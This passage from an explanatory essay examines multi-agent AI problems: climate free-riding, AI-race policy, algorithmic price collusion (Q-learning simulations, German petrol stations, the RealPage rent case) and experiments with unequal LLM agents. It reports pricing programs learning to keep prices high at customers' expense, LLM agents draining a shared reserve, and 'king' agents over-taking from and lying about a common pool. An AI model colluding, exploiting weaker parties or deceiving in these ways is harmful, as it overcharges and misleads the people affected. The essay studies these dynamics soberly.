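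Aklin and Mildenberger derived two predictions from the free-riding account: governments will make their own climate policies depend on what other governments do, and will do little until a treaty limits free-riding. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed states' climate policies and found support for neither prediction.

In *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction, so the tests could not count against those models. Suppose, for example, that a country can avoid ten million tonnes of emissions at $20 a tonne and another ten million at $60. Each tonne avoided saves the country $30 and the world $300. The country makes the $20 cuts without a treaty and regardless of what others do, but it skips the $60 cuts, although the world would gain far more than they cost. The country is therefore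 free-riding even though it acts alone and does not reciprocate.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, still argued that evidence for free-riding is missing. The example suggests that such evidence would be hard to find because the free-riding consists of cuts the country did not make. To identify those cuts, a researcher would need to know what the country would have done under a binding agreement.

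Later work does not fit either side neatly. In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) found that countries tended to adopt stricter environmental policies after others did, whereas free-riding models usually assume that a country does less when others do more. Across 40 countries between 1990 and 2020, a rise of one point in the average strictness of other countries' policies, on a scale from 0 to 6, went with a rise of about 0.86 points at home the next year, after allowing for each country's own trend. Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another whether green investment pays. He warns that these correlations do not establish a cause. A fall in the price of solar panels, for example, could move many governments at once.

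Melnick also repeats Kennard and Schnakenberg's point that a country can be divided over who pays for climate policy and still free-ride on other countries' efforts. Evidence of conflict within a country, whether over climate or AI, therefore does not rule out a coordination problem between countries.

Climate pledges also show reciprocity. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) found that countries pledged stronger targets at Glasgow if their closest political partners had submitted strong ones earlier under the Paris Agreement. But "we will if you will" offers may not win over foreign voters. In three experiments in ten major emitting countries, *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger) found that only unconditional pledges increased support abroad for ambitious policy.

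The climate record therefore shows that governments can act before anyone has solved the global problem, but not that distributive conflict matters instead of coordination. To separate the two accounts, a researcher needs predictions on which they differ. The parallel with AI is also limited, because a country that cuts its emissions alone pays a cost but does not usually give a rival the means to dominate it, as many people fear an AI developer would by slowing down. Coordination between rivals may therefore matter more for AI than for climate.

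### American AI policy, read both ways

A company's response to a safety rule that binds both it and its rivals is reasonably good evidence for one reading or the other. If the company cuts safety only because its rivals do, it should welcome the rule, but if it wants to keep its freedom or its lead, it should oppose the rule or support it only if the terms suit it.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm, would have required developers to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that urged Californians to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". This seems to fit the power reading, because investors were fighting the kind of common rule that the brake game supports. Defenders of the coordination reading can reply that the bill was not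 a common rule, because a state law might slow American companies but not Chinese ones. That reply depends on the claim that China is racing, which is disputed.

The opponents also kept spending on politics after the bill. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda". The spending by itself is weak evidence of motive, because a company can spend money on elections out of fear of a foreign rival or dislike of regulation. It shows more clearly that some of these companies and their investors were trying to change the rules, which teams in the race model cannot do.

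American policy on chip exports comes closer to Aklin and Mildenberger's test. From October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips to slow it down. The Trump administration cited the same rivalry with China as its reason for spreading American technology as widely as possible. Companies were split too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for tighter controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, called them misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. If the rivalry with China determined policy, we would not expect it to support opposite policies within a few years. A change in who had influence in Washington explains the reversal more easily.

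Beliefs changed along with the coalition, though. Important members of the Biden administration thought that AGI might come soon and give whoever built it first lasting dominance. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that premise. Without that prospect, it makes sense to sell chips and win the market, and a game theorist would say that the two administrations were playing different games. The reversal therefore counts against the idea that competition dictates one course of action, but it doesn't show that commercial interests caused the change.

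The founding of Anthropic fits the coordination reading best. According to Transformer, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to start the company, so people who thought the race was going too fast added a competitor to it. They could hope to be more careful than the others and to have more say over the technology than they would have had from outside, and the second motive also fits the power reading. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where every team faces the same pressure, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent at full enmity, with µ = 1 and no information.

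## What does each kind of analysis show about algorithmic pricing?

Nobody can yet measure the harm from the AI race, so most of the evidence about it concerns what companies and governments want. For algorithmic pricing, in which software sets or recommends a seller's prices, there are price records from before and after sellers adopted the software. The problem is also the reverse of the one in the brake game, because sellers can do harm by cooperating too well, which Hammond and colleagues class as collusion.

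Fisher (2025) points out that "algorithmic collusion" refers to several mechanisms. Competing sellers' programs may each learn by trial and error to keep prices high, without any contact between the sellers. Or the sellers may all give their data to one software company, which advises each of them. Economists have mostly simulated programs that learn separately, whereas the main American court case is about landlords who used the same software company.

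### Why nobody undercuts

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns 10 a day if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low price. A station that undercuts its neighbour takes most of the customers and earns 16 a day until the neighbour cuts its price too. Both then stay at the low price for ten days before returning to the high price.

The undercutter gains 6 for each day that its neighbour doesn't react, then loses 4 a day for ten days, or 40 in total. If the neighbour takes a week to notice, undercutting brings in 42 and costs 40, so it is barely profitable. If the neighbour has software that reacts within a day, undercutting brings in 6 and costs 40. Both stations then earn the most by staying at the high price, even if their owners have never spoken to each other.

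Economists call the ten days of low prices a punishment, and say that sellers collude if the prospect of punishment keeps prices high. High prices alone don't show collusion, since the sellers may have failed to discover that a lower price would earn them more.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn such behaviour without instructions. Two simulated firms sold competing products, and each used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A program could charge 15 different prices, and it remembered only what both firms had charged in the previous round. It therefore kept a table of 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for each price it might charge after each pair of previous prices. An estimate stood for all the profit the firm could expect from then on, with later profit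 counting for less. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the program updated the relevant estimate after each round like this:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

The last term lets a program learn that undercutting is a mistake. If a price cut earns a lot now but leads to a round in which the rival also charges little, the best estimate for that round is low, which lowers the estimate for the price cut. At first the programs chose prices at random to try everything. They did this less and less often, and after a million rounds they did it only about 2 per cent of the time.

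Calvano and colleagues scored profits on a scale where 0 is what firms make under ordinary competition and 100 is what they would make as a perfect cartel. The average was between 70 and 90 for every combination of learning settings they tried, and 85 in their main one. It fell to 64 with three firms and 56 with four.

To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival typically dropped to about 1.54 in the next round. In most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. More than 95 per cent of the time, the cut lost money for the firm that made it. When the programs were set to count the next round's profit for only about a third of the current round's, the score dropped to 16. Rounding in the list of prices could account for most of that 16.

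But the programs learned slowly. In a typical setting they took 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour, though their profits began to rise much earlier. Firms could train their programs before using them, but when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the score fell from 85 to about 20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced programs can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), however, finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, and cites a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

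### German petrol stations

Germany makes petrol stations disclose their prices, which gives researchers unusually detailed data and lets pricing software track every rival's prices. According to trade publications, such software became widely available there in 2017, but stations did not announce whether they had bought it.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred adoption of the software from stations' pricing behaviour, using a method that two of the four researchers explain in a shorter article of the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked at how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly they reacted to local weather. For each of the four markers, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply.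 If at least two of the changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as one would expect if software caused them.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an owner who already expected to raise prices might be more likely to buy the software. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology, and that its decisions should depend less than an owner's on conditions around any one station.

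By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average. The increase came from stations with local competitors. In the published paper, stations without them showed no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. That percentage applies to the margin, not the pump price, so a station that used to make 8 cents a litre would make about 11.

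The comparison with monopoly stations is the most informative part of the study because it can show whether software raises margins just by predicting demand better. If it does, it should also help a station with no rivals. The stations' behaviour also resembled the simulations. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

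Still, nobody observed the software, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since an early version of the study by Assad and others put the two increases at 9 per cent and, for pairs of stations only, 28 per cent.

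Other mechanisms can raise prices. In WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (2026), the economist Alexander MacKay says advanced pricing algorithms could leave customers worse off than if sellers had met and colluded. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that looking for punishments can miss some high prices that learning programs produce.

Unlike the two-firm brake game, the collusion model includes people who lose out. It measures harm by how much customers pay above the competitive price, which in the baseline simulation was 47 per cent above cost. The harm score would therefore be 0 even if ordinary competition left half a town unable to afford petrol.

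### RealPage and its landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. American states and the Justice Department accuse it of feeding the software with landlords' confidential data. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) alleges that this data included current rents, discounts and the apartments about to come on the market, and that RealPage used several strategies to get managers to accept its recommendations automatically.

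These allegations concern a shared adviser, so they could be true even if no program discovered collusion by itself. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion, in which rivals coordinate through a common partner instead of meeting one another.

The hub also makes the RealPage case less structural than the petrol station case. If one landlord had stopped using the software, the others could have carried on, but a change to RealPage's software would have affected all its customers at once. Under Google DeepMind's what-if test, any harm that such a change would have prevented is not structural, though the change might not have ended high rents.

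### What can a tenant refuse?

An analysis of rents as a question of power can start with what each side would do if the other said no. Suppose a tenant pays $1,500 a month, a similar flat nearby costs the same, and moving would cost $1,200, or $100 a month over a one-year lease. Even if no landlords collude, the landlord can raise the rent to almost $1,600 before the tenant would save money by leaving. If shared software then raises the rent of the other flat by 5 per cent, to $1,575, the landlord's limit rises to $1,675.

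Collusion accounts for $75 of the $175 that the landlord could add. The other $100 comes from the cost of moving and would remain if a court banned the software. The court also would not ask why the rent was $1,500 to begin with, which depends on how many flats the city has, who owns them and what tenants earn.

Landlords lose from a vacancy too, but a company with 10,000 flats can bear one more easily than a family can bear a search for a new home. Nguyen (2026), in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*, quotes a description of housing as the biggest cost for most Oregon families. In the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas of North Carolina, landlords allegedly used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. A tenant there who looked for a better offer could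 easily have found another landlord using the same software. The software also drew on confidential rents that tenants could not see.

Landlords can use a strong position without coordinating with each other. WOWO's *Indiana joins $48.5 million settlement over alleged deceptive rental practices* describes a case against Progress Residential, which rents out houses across the United States, and its partner Pretium. Public authorities accused them of hiding mandatory fees, mishandling deposits and stopping tenants from sharing reviews. A model of collusion does not cover these complaints, because one landlord could do all of these things alone.

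This analysis suggests different remedies. A cap on increases for sitting tenants would directly limit the $100, but it would add no flats and might discourage construction. Tenants who bargained as a group could threaten a landlord with many vacancies at once. New housing could lower the $1,500, but might take years.

### What did it cost, and who has paid?

Renters in a class action have settled with 41 landlords and management companies for $359.9 million. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* reports that the formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500, that is $30 to $195 a month. The landlords deny wrongdoing and the court has not ruled on the allegations, so these estimates are not findings of fact.

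Roughly $222 million remains after about $120 million for lawyers and some other costs, but notifying renters and handling claims will reduce that sum. If a million renters claimed, the average payment would be about $220. The settlement covers rent from October 2018 to November 2025, and a tenant who paid 5 per cent too much on a monthly rent of $1,500 would have lost $900 a year.

Most of an overcharge like this is a transfer from tenants to landlords. If every flat stays occupied, the higher rent makes landlords better off and tenants worse off, but the outcome is still Pareto efficient. Antitrust lawyers nevertheless sue over this transfer. An economic analysis of collusion can therefore include distributive conflict, at least between sellers and buyers, when someone has a reason to count it.

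In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage under the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing and monopolies. The department added six landlords to the suit in January 2025. RealPage settled with the department in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), paid no financial penalty.

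Under the settlement, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) adds that RealPage may not train its models on leases still in force. The company must also remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align rivals' prices, and ProPublica reports that a court-appointed monitor will check compliance. Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reports that a group favouring tougher enforcement criticised the deal, and that the government replied that the deal fully resolved the problem.

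The wider dispute was still continuing in early November 2026. A group of states rejected RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made their claims pointless, and around the start of October the court refused to throw out their case. Some landlords had settled with the states, including Greystar, one of the largest in the country, and Blackstone's LivCor, for $7 million each. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court in Tennessee approved the renters' settlement on 15 October. The renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining landlords continue.

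### The two analyses side by side

| | As collusion among agents | As a question of power |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Prices above the competitive level | Tenants' weak position, with or without collusion |
| Responsible parties | Sellers, and any software company that connects them | Those companies, large owners, and the governments that set housing and tenancy rules |
| Remedies | Tests to detect collusion, changes to software, antitrust law | Antitrust law, rent regulation, tenant organisation, more housing |

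Antitrust law appears in both columns because it can serve two purposes. A collusion analyst wants to restore the competitive price, while a tenants' group may want money back and a less powerful landlord. They can support the same lawsuit but disagree about what to do if competitive rents are still too high.

The collusion model leaves out why housing is scarce and who owns it, but raising those questions does not always help tenants. When RealPage settled, it complained of misinformation about its software and promised to work with policymakers on a housing policy that "expands housing supply", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. A shortage of homes does cause high rents, but that explanation also suits a company accused of helping landlords fix rents.

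That defence would be hard to answer with an account of power alone. Landlords were in a strong position before this software existed, so their strength cannot show whether the software raised rents. The German study could separate the effect of software on petrol prices from the effect of market power because it compared stations with rivals to stations without them. Anyone seeking compensation for tenants needs a similar comparison between actual rents and what rents would have been without the software.

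### How far did the models help in court?

The simulations contributed less to the RealPage case than one might expect. Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without communicating, is generally lawful. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the American cases over pricing algorithms have all depended on some kind of agreement. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. The claims against RealPage are also about people, who allegedly shared confidential data and followed common advice.

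Journalists seem to have been at least as important as economists. In 2022 ProPublica published an investigation in which legal experts said RealPage's software could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Renters began filing class actions late that year and eventually sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators.

Economic ideas are easier to see in the remedies. Some economists had urged authorities to examine the pricing rules inside the software, because regulators can read and test code, unlike a manager's thoughts. The federal settlement regulates particular features of RealPage's software, although this may owe more to the evidence in the case than to economists' work. Calvano and colleagues also proposed that courts demand suspect algorithms and test them in a simulated market. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024)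 describes a bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024, which would create an auditing tool for antitrust enforcers.

The remedies so far fit the agenda claim fairly well, because the settlements deal with data, software and money but not the supply or ownership of housing, though an antitrust court could hardly do otherwise. The closure claim fits less well, because states kept suing after the federal government had declared the problem solved, and New York passed a law against rent-setting software. Monterose (2026), in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, reports that a federal court has temporarily blocked part of the law and that RealPage wants the block to stay.

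The models may be more useful to campaigners in the next dispute. In the simulations, and apparently at the German petrol stations, programs kept prices high using only public price data. A ban on confidential data would not prevent that. Landlords advertise many of their rents, so tenants have a reason to ask what RealPage's software does with public data too. But flats vary much more than petrol does, and tenants usually sign for months at a time, so it is uncertain whether the same mechanism would work as well for rents.

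## Can power and inequality be built into the models?

In the RealPage case, landlords had software to help them set rents, and tenants had nothing comparable. If AI agents come to negotiate rents, wages and purchases for everybody, it will matter who has the better agent. The most constructive reply to the claim that multi-agent models leave out politics is that researchers can add such differences to a model and see whether its predictions change. Several recent experiments do this, either by giving people unequal agents or by giving one agent more authority than the others.

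### What makes agents unequal?

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the problem in *Agentic Inequality*, which first appeared in October 2025. They define agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality and number. Two of the paper's four authors, Iason Gabriel and Lewis Hammond, also worked on the Hammond report, which treated the subject more briefly.

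Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on whether anyone offers one where they live, whether they can afford it, and whether they know how to operate it. Quality covers reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools such as databases, and disposition. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity is how many agents a person can run at once. Several modest agents can sometimes outperform one better agent, although each additional near-identical copy adds less. A tenant might therefore have an agent without access to local rent data, while her landlord runs a hundred that monitor every flat in the city.

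Sharp and colleagues argue that agents change the old problem of unequal access to technology because they are delegates rather than tools. A spreadsheet helps its user do a job, but an agent takes over the goal and does the job without the user, so someone with many agents is like an employer with a large staff. Agents also compete directly. A landlord's agent may haggle with a tenant's agent, and then an improvement on one side can be a loss on the other. Some studies of AI as a tool found that it helped less experienced workers most, but Sharp and colleagues doubt that this levelling effect would last if agents ran whole workflows with little human input.

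Sharp and colleagues attribute agentic inequality partly to the cost of training leading models, which only a few companies can afford, and to higher prices for better or more numerous agents. When companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, users no longer depend on a provider, but they need their own computers and engineers. Governments might sell weakened versions of models abroad. Cloud providers, software platforms and banks control what agents can do, because an agent that cannot reach a database or make a payment can only give advice. Sharp and colleagues also describe how cheap agents could reduce inequality by claiming benefits for poor families, spotting deceptive prices and helping small firms compete with big ones.

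This work makes it hard to argue that multi-agent researchers have overlooked power. But *Agentic Inequality* is a framework, without a formal model or new data. It proposes things to measure, such as the use of agents by income group and the gap between free and paid agents, and it leaves open which distribution would be fair. Someone still needs to compare a model's predictions with and without inequality to find out whether it changes them.

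### Strong agents against weak ones

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of real vehicles, electronic devices and properties. The seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent had only the retail price and its own budget. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, across 50 products and five budgets.

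GPT-3.5, the oldest of the nine models, made the least profit as a seller. Most of the others made about 9.6 times as much, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much. These totals depend on both an agent's prices and how many sales it closed. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per sale but earned less overall than several other models because many of its negotiations failed.

A better agent helped sellers more than buyers. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the discount by only 2.6 points. This may be partly because the seller knew the wholesale cost. Sellers in consumer markets are mostly firms, so giving everyone equally good agents would not necessarily put shoppers and firms on an equal footing.

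Zhu and colleagues also varied something close to wealth. Buyers' budgets ranged from 120 per cent of the retail price down to 80 per cent of the wholesale cost, and buyers with less money got bigger discounts. Agents with large budgets tended to settle early, although they were instructed to get the lowest price they could. The bigger discounts don't show that having less money is an advantage. Buyers with small budgets can only accept low prices, so the deals they complete will tend to have large discounts, and the average leaves out buyers who made no deal. At the smallest budget, no price could satisfy both sides' instructions.

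Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and Claude agents traded for them with a budget of $100 each. The company ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, the company gave each person either Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, at random with even odds, so shrewder employees and those with better things to sell were no more likely to get the better model.

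For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one pair of runs, the same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. If people with weak agents don't know they are losing, they won't complain, and the matter may never reach a political agenda. But Anthropic had not told the employees which model they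 had, whereas people who choose a cheaper plan usually know they have done so.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic was comparing its own products. Anthropic also warns that the price differences may overstate the effect of a better model, since Opus agents may have found better opportunities. Still, the effect is in the same direction as the one Zhu and colleagues found.

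People can also end up unequal when they all use the same technology. In a third experiment, reported in *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), people wrote the instructions for buying and selling agents. The results were, if anything, more spread out than when people bargain in person, although one might expect agents to make them more alike. Who had written the instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. The three economists call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency", and in the summary that Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) reproduces, they suggest it as a new source of inequality.

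This is somewhat at odds with Project Deal, where telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. But Claude interviewed each participant in that project, and the answers shaped the agent's instructions. The interviews may have made up for differences in how well people give instructions. If so, better design could remove one source of inequality without giving anyone a stronger model.

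Most of what the weaker side lost in these experiments went to the stronger side. The Pareto test would not detect such a transfer, as in the Nash bargaining example. The experimenters found it because they recorded what each side got.

### Four equal users of one reserve

Most simulations of shared resources have started with agents as equals. In the fishing experiment by Piatti and colleagues, every agent had the same role and the same right to fish. Agents also had equal roles and rights in a newer study, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026).

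In their simulation, four copies of a language model each manage the electricity of a user who also generates some. Each user has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours by day and needs 10 at night, which leaves the four of them 11 short. They can draw on a shared reserve, cut some of their demand, or fall back on the grid. The reserve replenishes itself each round by

*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

where *S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* is its capacity and *r* is its rate of renewal. An empty reserve adds nothing, and neither does a full one. Replenishment is greatest when the reserve is half full, at *rK*/4. With a capacity of 60 and a rate of 0.611, that comes to about 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round.

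Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the rate and kept the agents' needs the same. When the reserve could replace the missing 11, the agents kept it in good condition. When it could replace at most 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, ten with each of three models, and had to rely more on the grid in later rounds. The shortfall was only 1.83 a round, and the agents could have roughly covered it by each going without about 0.46, less than 5 per cent of their night-time demand. The researchers also calculated that a single planner serving all four agents could have sustained the reserve. They call the result a coordination failure, and the term fits because the agents ran down something they all needed later.

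The four agents have equal stakes by design. They have the same needs, surplus and access, and in a shortage each receives the same fraction of what it asks for. Laboratory studies suggest that differences among users increase overuse, so removing these differences allowed the researchers to show that agents drain a reserve even without that cause.

But equality also removes most of the dispute over who should cut back. If one user needs the electricity for a dialysis machine and another heats a swimming pool, an equal cut is no longer the obvious answer, and two plans that both save the reserve could treat these users very differently. The simulation has no such users, and its agents cannot communicate or make rules, so it cannot show which plan they would choose or who would get to choose.

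### Adding a boss or a king

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gives one agent more authority than the others. The design follows a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, who found that such authority damaged cooperation among people.

Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round an agent may take up to $30, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. An agent's payoff for the round is

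(amount it took) / 3 + (amount left in the pool) / 4

so every $3 that an agent takes earns it 1 and costs all four agents 0.75 each. In the equal version, everyone chooses at the same time. In another version, a boss chooses after seeing what the other three have taken but can still take only $30. A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the harshest version, only the king knows how big the pool is, and he may lie about it.

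Suppose three peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, everyone gets 20, and the remaining $60 doubles to $120. If he takes all $75, he gets 25, the peasants get 5 each, and the game ends. He gains 5 in that round but gives up about 20 in every later one. So unless the game is almost over, a greedy king harms himself as well as his subjects.

Many of the models took too much from the pool anyway. Borah tested 11, with five runs of each version. Compared with the equal version, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could lie. Under authority the pool could run out, but whether it did depended on the model. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run among equals and under a boss, but in none under a king. GPT-4o kept it going in every run even under a king,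 as long as he could not lie.

These results answer the claim that multi-agent models leave out politics, at least for this game, because changing who holds power changes the predicted outcome. They also show that rules can matter. The boss is in effect a king with a $30 limit, and for GPT-5, whether the pool survived depended on that limit.

Borah's main measure is still whether the pool lasts, which measures waste. He also reports how evenly the agents shared the payoffs, with a score of 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. The score is 1 if everyone gets 20, and 0.625 if the king gets 25 and the peasants get 5 each. The average score fell by 4.3 per cent with a boss, 14.6 per cent with a king and 28.6 per cent with a king who could lie. But the score reflects only payoffs, so a mild king who takes no more than his subjects scores 1, even though he could ruin them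 in any round.

### Measuring power that nobody uses

In 2025 Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure that also counts unused power. They intended it as a goal for AI systems that would protect human power. Roughly, it asks how many different goals a person could reach and how reliably. In simplified form,

power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals *g*, of *p*(*g*)²

Here *p*(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if she tried, given how everyone else would respond. Squaring the probabilities makes one goal she is certain to reach count for more than two goals she has a 50% chance of reaching. The logarithm sets the scale, so that someone who is sure to reach whichever of four goals she picks scores 2, and someone who is sure to reach one goal but can't reach any other scores 0.

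The measure distinguishes between the two equally paid workers in the earlier example, one of whom has a boss free to fire her on a whim. Suppose the list has four goals: keeping the job, keeping it after criticising the boss, keeping it after joining a union, and finding similar work elsewhere. The secure worker's probabilities might be 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 3.25, which gives a score of about 1.7. The insecure worker's probabilities might be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which give a score of about 0.8. The scores differ even if neither woman ever criticises her boss.

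One can also combine people's power in a way that penalises inequality. A simple method is to add up 1 divided by each person's sum of squares and put a minus sign in front. For these two workers, the result is −0.88. If the same total were split evenly, with 2.5 each, the result would be −0.80, which is better.

So a formula can represent domination as well as income, but someone has to choose which goals it counts. If those goals include changing the law on dismissal, the measure covers authority over the rules. Otherwise, a worker with no say in the law can score as high as one who helped write it. The measure also requires a good account of how bosses, courts and colleagues would respond, which is hard to get in real workplaces.

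### Who owns the marketplace?

Critics can accept all these results and still object that the experiments measure inequality among users without examining who owns the infrastructure or who has authority over the rules. Here is what each experiment varied and held constant.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Each side's model and the buyer's budget | The seller's better information and the rules of bargaining |
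| Imas and colleagues | Who wrote an agent's instructions | The marketplace itself |
| Anthropic | Which model each person had | The company's control of the agents and the market |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | How fast the reserve renewed itself | Equal needs and access, with no way to make rules |
| Borah | What one agent could take and know | Who held that position, with no way to remove or punish them |

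The objection is strongest against the energy study, in which even the users are equal. It is weaker against Borah, who varies authority but gives the peasants no way to challenge it. It does not hold against *Agentic Inequality*, which discusses the owners of infrastructure at length but includes no experiment.

A simple calculation with Anthropic's figures suggests why ownership matters. Suppose the better agent costs $20 a month more than the weaker one. Someone who makes nine purchases a month saves about $22 with it, which covers the extra cost. Someone who makes five saves only about $12, which doesn't. Those who trade most will therefore get the better agents.

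Now suppose a seller who makes nine sales a month upgrades as well. The seller's agent raises the price of each item by $2.68 and the buyer's agent lowers it by $2.45. If the two effects add up, the price ends up 23 cents higher than it would have been with two weak agents. Buyer and seller each pay $20 a month for almost no change in price, and neither can cancel alone without losing more than the fee. This is the brake game again, except that the AI company collects $40 a month, and researchers who measured inequality between the two users would find almost none.

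The better agents also closed more deals, some of which may have benefited both sides, so the example is unfair to them in one respect. It also counts partly against the critics, because a modeller can show where the money goes by adding the owner as another player and including a fee.

Besides charging fees, online platforms can block or slow down people's agents, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do this, often without telling the users. Many platforms forbid automated access in their terms of service. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over agents that shop for Perplexity's users, and Pattison and colleagues see a standard forming in that case that would require agents to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. A shopper with an excellent agent might then get no deal at all, a possibility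 that none of the bargaining experiments includes.

Seth Lazar, a co-author of the paper, also co-wrote the *Science* editorial against a narrowly technical safety agenda. He and his colleagues propose that people should normally be free to send an agent wherever they may go themselves, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. They accept that unequal agents may let richer people dominate poorer ones, but reply that agents could also weaken platforms' power over everyone. An experiment to weigh these two effects would have to vary both the platform's powers and the quality of the agents.

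Borah's game could also let the peasants vote before each round on whether to limit the king to $30, and let the king try to talk them out of it, buy one of them off or lie about the pool. The agents would then also be fighting over who controls the rules. The experimenter would still decide who gets a vote, but could vary that between runs.

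## Does it answer the critique to say that models are incomplete?

Every model leaves something out, even if researchers add political features such as a ruler or voting. Many modellers see nothing wrong with that. They argue that it is useful to isolate one mechanism, such as the pressure on two firms to drop safety precautions. An incomplete model can be useful, just as a street map is useful without showing house prices. So a researcher can leave politics out of a model without denying that politics matters.

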